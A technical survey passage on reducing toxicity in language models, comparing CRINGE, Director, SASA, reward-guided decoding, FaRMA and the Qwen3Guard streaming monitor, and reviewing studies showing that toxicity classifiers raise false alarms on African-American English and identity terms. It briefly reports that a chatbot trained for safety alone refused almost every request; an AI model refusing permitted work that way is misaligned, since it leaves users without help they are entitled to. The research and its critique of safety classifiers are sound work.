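A chatbot trained with unlikelihood or CRINGE needs no more memory or time per reply than the original. This is a large advantage over FUDGE or PPLM but probably a small one over Director, whose second output layer should add very little time if the chatbot runs 22 decoder layers for each token. The Director paper gives the 400-million-parameter chatbot 22 encoder layers and 2 decoder layers. Adolphs and colleagues list the reverse, which seems more likely because Xu and colleagues give 2 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers for the larger BlenderBot.

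CRINGE's simpler architecture may matter more in practice. CRINGE changes a few lines of the training code, and the trained model runs on any software that could run the original chatbot, while Director needs software that can combine two output layers at every step. CRINGE's safety is also harder to remove than a filter or Director's guidance, because removing it takes further training.

The disadvantage is that the developer has to choose the strength in advance. The weight α and the number of rounds both affect how cautious the chatbot becomes, and both are fixed once training ends. With Director, one model can run at w = 5 on a website for teenagers and at w = 1 for novelists, and an operator who sees too many evasive replies can lower w the same day. With CRINGE, each setting would need a separate model with its own training and safety tests.

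## Do lower toxicity scores mean safer text? Two studies from 2021

Most of the safety figures for Director, GeDi, CRINGE and competing methods come from classifiers, and people have checked only a few of those figures. Two studies from 2021 examined whether lower toxicity scores mean safer text, and how else detoxification affects a language model.

### Three ways of detoxifying one model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind studied a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They tried three methods for reducing toxicity, separately and together.

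"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" tested three methods. The first filtered the training data by removing every page that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold, then trained the model from scratch on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages. The second filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third method was PPLM.

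The table gives the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt.

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Output filtering was the best single method, even with only four continuations to choose from. PPLM did much worse on toxic prompts than in the 2020 test by Gehman and colleagues, where it steered a different language model and scored 0.49.

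### False alarms after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three annotators read each one and said whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. Detoxification worked by this standard, because the average human rating mostly fell when the average Perspective score did.

The disagreement was about the continuations with the highest scores. Among those that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as detoxification got stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false alarms. For toxic prompts, the rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores in this top range fell from 0.65 for the original model to 0.13 with the strictest training filter. (A value of 1 would mean that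 both put the continuations in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated.)

Detoxifying a model can make a larger share of a toxicity classifier's flags wrong, even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 continuations are toxic, and a classifier catches 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 80 toxic continuations and 18 harmless ones, so about four in five of its flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic continuations, the same classifier flags 8 toxic and about 20 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

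Many of the false alarms involved identity words. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

A further drop in toxicity probability from 0.02 to 0.01 may therefore mean that the model has stopped writing harmless sentences about gay people. Readers can't distinguish this from a real improvement using the score alone.

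### The damage to text by and about minority groups

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, it did about as well on C4 as an ordinary model with less than a third of the parameters. The loss per token (the average of −log P) rose by 7% on the least toxic web pages and by 34% on the most toxic. However, human raters gave all versions similar marks for grammar, clarity and consistency with the prompt.

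The loss increased more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model had nearly the same loss for women and men (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering, the loss rose more for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-Aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white Americans. The original model already had a higher loss on African-American English (5.53 against 4.77).

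A small change in loss doesn't prove that a method is fair. Suppose an output filter passes only one in a hundred texts about women and every text about anything else. Texts about women would almost disappear from the output, yet the loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046 per token. Welbl and colleagues make this point about their own output filter, which raised the loss by a similar small amount for every group.

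They also used tweets in both dialects as prompts. By Perspective's scores, the original model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after African-American English and 0.59 after White-Aligned English. The strictest training filter lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects. Their average toxicity scores were 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 after. The human test used only 100 samples per model and dialect, so it could have missed a small gap. A developer who relied on Perspective would conclude that the filtered model was still more toxic after African-American English, and might filter harder, which would make the model even worse at that dialect.

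### Stronger guidance, more damage

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Albert Xu (not Jing Xu of the BlenderBot papers), Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and an output filter that picked the best of ten continuations. They measured the model's perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets. One set was in White-Aligned English, another expressed the same content in African-American English, and a third mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

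PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities. GeDi and further training also raised perplexity disproportionately on those tweets and on African-American English. Output filtering doesn't change the model's token probabilities, so this test couldn't measure its effect.

Xu and colleagues also varied GeDi's guidance strength, w. With guidance off, perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-Aligned English. As the strength increased, the ratio rose to almost 400. Xu and colleagues ran GeDi's main perplexity test at w = 0.3 because the recommended strength, w = 30, made perplexity nearly infinite.

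The gap grows so fast because the weighting rule can turn a small bias in the classifier into the almost complete exclusion of a word. Suppose a dialect word has a safety score of 0.4, while its White-Aligned equivalent has 0.8. At w = 1, guidance halves the odds of the dialect word relative to its equivalent. At w = 5 it divides them by 32, and at w = 30 by about a billion.

To see how this affected the writing, Xu and colleagues gave each model the first half of a tweet and had it write 30 more tokens. They used 100 prompts, half in African-American English and half in White-Aligned English, and crowdworkers compared each model's continuations with plain GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but they generally made the text worse, and more so after African-American English prompts. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations more relevant than GPT-2's only half as often after African-American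 English prompts as after White-Aligned English ones.

Xu and colleagues argue that detoxified models also struggle to understand minority dialects, so speakers might have to change how they write to get good answers. Perplexity is weak evidence for this in GeDi's case, because GeDi only reweights the main model's output. High perplexity shows that the system seldom writes the dialect, but it may still understand it. The drop in relevance is better evidence, because a chatbot that understands a message but can't use the most natural words to answer it is still less useful to the person who wrote it.

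### How the bias gets into the guide

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used to train all four methods, in which two kinds of bias link dialect and identity words to the "toxic" label.

One bias comes from which comments end up in the data. People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words for them appear often in toxic comments. If "gay" is six times as common in toxic comments as in clean ones, Bayes' rule with equal priors and no earlier text gives it a safety probability of 1/7, compared with 1/2 for a neutral word. At w = 5, guidance then divides the ratio of its probability to the neutral word's by about 500.

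Toxicity classifiers also pick up bias from annotators, who often don't know African-American English and mistake it for rudeness. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review the evidence for this in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Annotators called fewer of those tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

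The problem may be worse when a classifier guides each token than when it filters finished replies. A filter can score all of "My brother is gay and we're all going to his wedding", but a classifier guiding each token has to score "gay" when the sentence so far is "My brother is". That score depends mostly on how often such openings turn abusive in the training data. Director's training labels "gay" unsafe in every toxic message that contains it, even when the insult is another word. Arora and colleagues did not report Director's results by dialect or identity group, so how much this affects Director is unknown.

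### When the guide and the judge make the same mistakes

A biased guide appears to work well if the classifier that evaluates it has the same bias. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 unsafe replies, and the guide recognises 70 of them and replaces those with safe ones. If the evaluating classifier also recognises 70% of unsafe replies, but its errors are independent of the guide's, it would flag 21 of the remaining 30. If it misses exactly the same replies as the guide, it would flag none, and the chatbot would get a perfect score despite the 30 unsafe replies.

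The score also overstates safety when the classifier that guides the chatbot and the one that scores it raise the same false alarms. Suppose the scoring classifier wrongly flags ten harmless replies that mention gay people. A guiding classifier with the same bias steers the chatbot to other replies, so the number of flagged replies falls by ten although the chatbot is no safer.

Real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. Director's classifier head and the judge were trained on the same three datasets, which may help explain why people accepted far fewer of Director's replies than the judge did.

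Welbl and colleagues evaluated text with Perspective and used a different classifier for the output filter, to avoid using the same classifier for both. Their training filter, however, used Perspective. After the strictest training filter, Perspective's rank correlation with human ratings over all the rated continuations fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while the other classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. This fits the idea that filtering with Perspective mainly removes the abuse that Perspective can detect. But the output filter, which used the other classifier, also lowered Perspective's correlation, to 0.35, so sharing a classifier does not fully explain the drop.

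In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They warn that using it for both hides its errors, because the evaluation can't reveal what the filter wrongly removed.

### A judge that changes and then shuts down

Perspective's developer, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, also retrained it without always telling users. This shifted scores on RealToxicityPrompts and on HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' old outputs in April 2023, less than six months after HELM was released. The share of text rated toxic changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001, for example, moved from 35th place to 23rd.

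Researchers can also mix two versions of Perspective within one experiment. RealToxicityPrompts divides its prompts into toxic and harmless by their 2020 scores. If someone keeps that division but scores new continuations with a later version, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the later version scores as harmless. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when one version scores everything. They recommend keeping a fixed set of texts for each benchmark and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too.

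Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will no longer be able to use it to score a new chatbot's replies. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts.

The obvious replacements have similar faults. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name.

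### Possible remedies

Xu and colleagues suggest either collecting better labels, for example by changing the instructions to annotators, or training classifiers to ignore misleading associations. Better instructions make annotation more expensive, and Xu and colleagues say the training methods available in 2021 were far from perfect. Balancing the labels would help only with the groups and dialects that somebody thought to include.

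Weaker guidance has milder side effects. Welbl and colleagues note that their filtering thresholds, between 0.05 and 0.2, were far below the 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. Such low thresholds remove many pages that Perspective rates as only possibly toxic, and Jigsaw's work on reducing bias concentrated on higher scores. Filtering the training data at 0.2 kept 85% of the pages and raised the loss on the least toxic ones only from 2.30 to 2.33, compared with 2.47 at the strictest threshold. Combined with the output filter, it gave a toxicity probability of 0.02 on harmless prompts and 0.16 on toxic ones. These are twice the figures for the strictest threshold but far below the original model's 0.44 and 0.87. For a guide like Director's, the equivalent is to use the lowest w that makes replies acceptably safe, and to check how that setting affects different dialects.

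Human evaluation is the most direct check, but raters have biases too. Welbl and colleagues did not tell their raters about dialect, and acknowledge that some may not have known that African Americans use certain slurs among themselves without hostility. The researchers think a language model should avoid such words anyway, since it doesn't belong to any group. Rating toxic text is also unpleasant, and 62% of the annotators said at least once during the project that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

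### Bias in current guard models

Guard models, today's safety filters, still flag text about different groups at different rates, but the size of the bias is hard to measure. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on sentences from the web and compared how often each flagged sentences mentioning different groups.

| Guard model | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
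|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The sentences about each group had different content, so these differences don't reflect bias alone. At least one older filter had already flagged each sentence, and a list of sexual words matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender people. In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged. But they were deciding whether to remove text from training data, and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed.

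*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) used a better-controlled test, with 421 sentence templates in which only the group mentioned changed. Across four current language models, the differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared, but missed abuse remained a problem. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike. However, these were general-purpose models prompted to detect hate speech, not guard models, and only 96 of the templates were harmless.

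Words whose meaning depends on the speaker remain difficult for moderation systems. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. No system's verdicts reliably matched those of annotators from those groups, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The test is somewhat unfair to guard models such as WildGuard because it counts every "harmful" verdict as a judgment that the slur was hostile.

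The bias also extends beyond English. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two multilingual guard models, on hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but still performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

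None of these tests gives a guard model the same message in two English dialects, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-2. The closest recent evidence concerns reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were 4% less accurate on average for African American Language than for mainstream white English. The models also often gave the dialect lower scores and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect. Controlled Decoding is guided by a reward model, so it could pick up this bias without using a toxicity classifier.

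## Per-token safety classifiers on today's chat models

Director's classifier head calculates safety scores from the chatbot's own hidden state. Researchers have since tried this idea on models with billions of parameters, including instruction-tuned ones, which developers train further to follow requests and hold conversations. They use the scores either to steer the reply by changing the next token's probabilities, as Director does, or to stop the reply once the text becomes unsafe.

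Steering takes more computation than stopping. After "You are a", a steering classifier has to score every likely next token, while a stopping classifier scores only the text the model has already written. But if a steering classifier wrongly penalises a harmless word, the model uses another one and the user probably doesn't notice, whereas a stopping classifier that wrongly flags the word cuts the reply off mid-sentence.

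### SASA: a boundary inside a frozen model

SASA (Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling) steers a language model with a single flat boundary between toxic and clean text, without changing the model's weights. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 2 million comments from a labelled Jigsaw collection through the model and kept the hidden state at each comment's last token. They counted comments with a toxicity label above zero as toxic, which gave about 600,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million clean ones. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 as *Large Language Models can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*.

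The boundary comes straight from a formula. SASA assumes that the hidden states of toxic and clean comments form two bell-shaped clouds with different centres, μ_toxic and μ_clean, but the same spread, Σ. The best boundary between two such clouds is flat, and a candidate token's distance from it is

margin(v) = w · (h(text so far + v) − b) / ‖w‖

where w = Σ⁻¹(μ_clean − μ_toxic)/2 and b is the midpoint between the two centres. The margin is positive on the clean side and negative on the toxic side. SASA applies a softmax to the candidates' margins, so that they become shares adding up to 1, and then chooses tokens by

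P(v) ∝ P_LM(v) × exp(β × share(v))

Ko and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between keeping the expected share high and staying close to the original probabilities. The proof doesn't show that the margin measures toxicity, so the case for SASA still depends on experiments.

Because the shares add up to 1, the effect of β depends on the number of candidates, so an operator can't judge the strength of the guidance from β alone. Suppose one token has a margin of 0.3 and the others have 0.1. With two candidates, β = 10 multiplies the first token's odds by 2.7. With 100 candidates, the same β multiplies its odds against each of the others by only 1.02, and even β = 500 multiplies them by 3.

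SASA also needs the hidden state after each candidate, so the large model has to process every candidate. Ko and colleagues limit this work to the tokens on the nucleus-sampling shortlist. *Root Defence Strategies* (2024) describes a method that takes less computation. A small network with one fully connected layer and one transformer layer predicts each candidate's hidden state, and a classifier scores the candidates from these predictions.

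### How well SASA works

Ko and colleagues compared SASA with Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), which uses a separate reward model to score candidates. They ran both on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 without instruction tuning and generated 25 continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. The dataset's hard prompts are those that had consistently led earlier models to produce toxic text. They measured perplexity with a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

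| Method | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, hard prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.190 | 5.14 | 0.974 | 5.28 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.069 | 5.65 | 0.765 | 5.92 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.039 | 6.08 | 0.580 | 6.86 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.027 | 6.41 | 0.499 | 7.33 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.054 | 7.01 | 0.686 | 6.75 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.035 | 7.34 | 0.569 | 7.03 |
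| SASA, β = 500 | 0.021 | 7.59 | 0.447 | 7.20 |

SASA reaches the lowest toxicity, but on harmless prompts RAD offers a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. RAD has a toxicity of 0.027 at a perplexity of 6.41, while SASA has a toxicity of 0.054 at a perplexity of 7.01. RAD also does better on GPT-2 Large, where it scores 0.012 and SASA scores 0.036 at a perplexity of about 10. On hard prompts, SASA does better than RAD only at its strongest settings, and nearly half of the prompts still produce at least one toxic continuation.

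SASA did better than RAD on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. At β = 500, its toxicity probability was 0.018, compared with 0.085 for RAD, and its perplexity was 6.3, compared with 10.5.

The largest improvement on hard prompts came with an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where SASA cut the toxicity probability from 0.892 to 0.171. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes the hidden states more informative about toxicity. But it may also leave more harmless words among the candidates, which would make any steering method work better. They give no perplexity for this model, so it's unclear how much fluency was lost. The prompts are half-sentences for the model to continue, so the test doesn't show how it would reply to a user's insult.

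Much of the toxicity that remains with SASA seems to be ordinary swearing. When Ko and colleagues added a 403-word blocklist to SASA on Llama-2, expected maximum toxicity on the hard prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178. Swear words should be the easiest kind of toxicity to detect, so SASA probably fails to avoid them because the model's shortlist of next words contains no harmless ones. A word filter forces the model to choose words from further down its list, which would also explain why perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

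The toxicity scores may flatter SASA, because Jigsaw's comments define its boundary and Jigsaw's Perspective API scores the results.

On Llama-2, one test run took 2.9 hours without guidance, 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 hours with RAD. Ko and colleagues ran RAD without reusing earlier computation, its main way of saving time, so these results don't show that SASA is faster than RAD. SASA's overhead was 7% on Llama-2 and 38% on GPT-2 Large. The Llama-2 figure is surprisingly low for a method that puts several candidates through a 7-billion-parameter network at each step. Processing the candidates together on one graphics card may partly explain it. SASA needed more memory than RAD on Llama-2 (17.3 gigabytes against 16.7), even though SASA has no second model.

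### Reward models that score every next token at once

Deng and Raffel had to run RAD's reward model on each candidate token. Troshin and colleagues replaced its output layer with one that scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass, as Director's classifier head does:

score(v) = w · h + h · (W e_v)

Here h is the reward model's hidden state before the candidate, and e_v is the candidate's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. Training fits the vector w and the square matrix W. The term w · h is a score for the text so far. It is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax, and only the other term affects which token the model picks.

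Director learns a separate row of weights for every token. Troshin and colleagues instead use a matrix W to calculate each row from the token's embedding, which they keep fixed during training. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a rare insult can get a low score because a common one does. This should help with words that hardly appear in the labelled data, which are one of Director's weak points. With GPT-2 Small, W has about 590,000 weights, while a Director-style head would have 38.6 million.

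Troshin and colleagues also handle unfamiliar words differently from Director. Director's label normalisation pulls the scores of unfamiliar words towards 0.5, which can leave them below the scores of familiar harmless words. The new reward model pulls the h · (W e_v) term towards zero for randomly drawn tokens, so an unfamiliar word gets about the same score as the text before it.

Scoring all tokens at once limits what the classifier can learn. Its scores form a table with a row for every unfinished text and a column for every possible next token. A one-pass model calculates each row from the d numbers in h, so the table can contain at most d independent patterns (its rank). Director's scores have the same limit before the sigmoid, with d = 1,024. A rule that allows each first name with only one surname would need as many patterns as there are names. On an artificial task of this kind with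 1,024 rows, RAD fitted the data almost perfectly, but the one-pass version, with 768 numbers in its hidden state, could not.

Toxicity seems to need fewer patterns. Troshin and colleagues found that a table of rank 256 could reproduce the toxicity labels almost exactly. This is weak evidence by itself, because most unfinished texts occur only once in the data, so only one next token in their row has a known label and the rest of the row can hold anything. However, the researchers also filled in whole rows with RAD's scores and found that RAD had not learned more patterns than its hidden state has dimensions, although it could have.

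The one-pass model trained to imitate RAD's scores gave nearly the same trade-off between toxicity and fluency as RAD on GPT-2 Large and on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. A version trained directly on the labels was slightly less fluent.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, built a similar reward model called FaRMA and trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. It has the architecture of an ordinary language model, with an output for every token. Their training also pushes the value of an unfinished text towards that of its best possible continuation:

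V(text so far) = max over v of V(text so far + v)

Controlled Decoding instead uses the average value of the possible continuations. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, one opening leads equally often to a reply worth 6 and a reply worth −6, while another always leads to a reply worth 4. Controlled Decoding scores the first opening 0, while FaRMA scores it 6. Both score the second opening 4, so only FaRMA ranks the first higher. FaRMA's choice is better only if later guidance reliably avoids the bad reply. If that reply is abusive and the chatbot samples its tokens, the average may be the safer guide.

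Rashid and colleagues tested FaRMA on dialogues with Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for conversation. A separate reward model scored how helpful and harmless the replies were. PPO and DPO are two common ways of training the language model itself on preferences.

| Method | Average reward | Minutes for 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.24 | 27 |
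| FaRMA, same size as the chatbot | 1.80 | 5 |
| FaRMA, half the size | 1.41 | 3 |
| DPO | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA was more than five times as fast as Controlled Decoding, which called its reward model ten times per token. The rewards have standard errors of 0.12 to 0.22, so the test can't show whether FaRMA's reward differs from that of DPO or PPO. The test also doesn't measure toxicity separately from helpfulness.

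The main difference from Director is where the hidden state comes from.

| Method | Network that supplies the hidden state | How it scores a token | Extra passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | the chatbot, trained with the head | the token's own row of weights | none |
| SASA | the chatbot, frozen | one boundary for all text | one per candidate |
| Troshin and colleagues | a separate small model | the token's embedding and a shared matrix | one |
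| FaRMA | a separate model, half or full size | the token's own output | one |

A separate network costs memory and time, but developers can train it fully without changing the chatbot.

### Heads that watch the reply

ShieldHead, from 2025, resembles Director most closely. According to *TrajGuard* (2026), it adds a safety head to the chat model's output layer, scores tokens and removes high-risk candidates at each decoding step. Because it intervenes before an unsafe token appears, it is closer to steering than to ending the reply.

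The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is purely a monitor. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It runs beside the chatbot as a separate network. Both models receive the user's message, and Qwen3Guard then receives each token of the reply as soon as the chatbot generates it.

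The guard has two heads on its last hidden state, one for the user's message and one for the reply. After each token, the reply head gives probabilities for three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and for categories of harm such as violence or self-harm. The guard flags a reply only when two tokens in a row are labeled controversial or unsafe, so that a single odd score doesn't trigger it. The surrounding software can then end the reply.

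A monitor's head can be tiny because it scores only one text at a time. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes a head with 2,048 weights and two constants that turns 1,024 numbers into a safe score and an unsafe score. Director's head on GPT-2 Medium has 51 million weights because it scores every possible next token. The previous HaloGuard wrote its verdict as text, so checking a reply token by token would have required writing a new verdict after each one.

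### Finding the token where the harm begins

In Director's training data, every token of an abusive message is labelled unsafe, which helps a steering classifier avoid dangerous openings. But a monitor trained this way might cut off harmless replies that begin like abusive ones. Zhao and colleagues write that earlier token-level classifiers, including ShieldHead, typically approximated token labels from sentence labels or learned them indirectly.

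They label each unsafe training reply in four steps:

1. For every prefix of the reply, several language models write possible endings.
2. The version of Qwen3Guard that reads finished replies checks those endings. The prefix passes to the next step if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
3. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the prefix alone and decides whether it is already unsafe.
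4. The first token to fail both checks marks the boundary. That token and all later ones get the reply's label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

In "You are a complete idiot", the prefix "You are a complete" could fail the 85% test because nearly every ending might be an insult. But the larger model would not flag those four words as unsafe, so the unsafe label should start at "idiot". Unlike FUDGE's classifier, which learns to predict the ending, this guard learns to detect harm already in the text.

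The procedure takes a lot of computation, since a 300-token reply needs 3,000 endings at ten per prefix. But developers do this computation only once, and people don't have to label individual tokens.

### Accuracy, delay and cost

Zhao and colleagues compared the streaming guard with the version that reads finished replies. The table gives average F1 for detecting unsafe replies.

| Guard size | English, finished reply | English, streaming | Multilingual, finished reply | Multilingual, streaming |
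|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

Streaming lowers scores by between 1.8 and 3.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter streaming guard still beats WildGuard, which reads the whole reply and averages 79.9 on the same English tests. This comparison favors Qwen3Guard, because its averages use whichever treatment of "controversial" works better on each test, while an operator would have to choose one in advance.

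Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid when a streaming guard judges a reply before it is finished. If a reply quotes an insult in order to condemn it, a guard that reads the whole reply can take the condemnation into account, but a streaming guard may already have stopped the reply. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, therefore counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point.

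This also makes false alarms more likely in long replies. If a guard wrongly flags one token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 5% of harmless 500-token replies and 18% of harmless 2,000-token ones. Requiring two flags in a row would nearly eliminate these interruptions if errors were independent, but a guard that misclassifies one token is likely to misclassify the next, because the two follow almost the same text. F1 doesn't measure how often false alarms occur, since it combines them with missed harm.

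To measure delay, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 replies. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in almost 86% of cases, but Zhao and colleagues had removed replies on which the annotators disagreed, so the remaining ones were probably easier. Detection was slower when the text included a model's reasoning before its answer, with the guard finding the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about two thirds of 569 cases. Because an insult takes only a word or two, even a flag in the right sentence may come too late if the user sees each token as soon as it is generated.

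The streaming guard uses less computation than repeated checks of the whole text. Zhao and colleagues ran the finished-reply version after every 32 tokens, and it reread the whole reply so far each time. At that rate, it reads 4,352 tokens for a 512-token reply and about 66,600 for a 2,048-token reply, while the streaming guard reads each token once. Compared with a filter that runs once at the end, streaming doesn't reduce the reading on a harmless reply, but it does shorten the user's wait.

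### Going back instead of stopping

Zhao and colleagues combined their 4-billion-parameter guard with CARE, a program that holds back 40 tokens while the guard checks them. If the guard raises a flag, CARE doesn't end the conversation. It deletes the unsafe passage, prompts the chatbot to reflect on the problem and lets it try again, up to five times.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B with harmful requests. In a separate experiment, they trained the same chatbot by reinforcement learning, using the finished-reply guard to reward safe replies. The table gives two judges' results with the chatbot's reasoning mode off.

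| Set-up | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Streaming guard with CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | – |
| Trained for safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Trained for safety and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

CARE greatly improved safety and also raised the quality score assigned by Qwen3-235B from 50.0 to 66.4. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. With reasoning switched on, the wait was 101 tokens, and the stricter judge rated only 72.0% of replies safe.

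Training the chatbot for both safety and helpfulness did as well as the streaming guard without reasoning and better with it (83.4%), and it adds no delay. The comparison favours training, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. Rewarding safety alone made the chatbot refuse almost everything, much as BlenderBot 3x overused its canned line. A streaming guard is still useful when the operator can't retrain the chatbot or the safety rules change often.

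### Are frozen hidden states good enough?

Director was less safe when Arora and colleagues froze its 400-million-parameter chatbot and trained only the classifier head. A larger model might represent toxicity clearly enough for a small classifier to work without changing the network. SASA shows that the frozen hidden states of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters contain useful information, but it doesn't show that this is because of the models' size.

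At β = 500 on harmless prompts, SASA cut the toxicity probability from 0.191 to 0.008 for GPT-2 Large and from 0.190 to 0.021 for Llama-2, which is nine times larger. But perplexity rose by 83% for GPT-2 Large and 48% for Llama-2, so neither model clearly did better. The stronger result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to come from instruction tuning rather than size, but the two Llama models also differ in training data and model generation.

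SASA also has an easier task than Director's frozen head, because it runs each candidate through every layer before scoring it, whereas Director has to score all candidates from the hidden state that precedes them. A frozen model may encode that "You are a complete idiot" is toxic without encoding, at "complete", a safety score for every word that could follow. The one-pass reward models don't show whether frozen models encode such scores, because Troshin et al. and Rashid et al. both trained the networks that supply the hidden states.

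Frozen states are better suited to stopping, since the token being judged has already passed through the whole network. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these states. *NExT-Guard* describes a streaming monitor, SCM, that typically uses such probes and learns from detailed labels on parts of replies. *TrajGuard* instead tracks how the chat model's hidden states change from token to token, and needs neither fine-tuning nor a separately trained safety model.

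A probe adds almost no computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs about 8 billion. But unlike Qwen3Guard, a probe works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on, so developers have to fit and test a new one whenever they retrain the chatbot.
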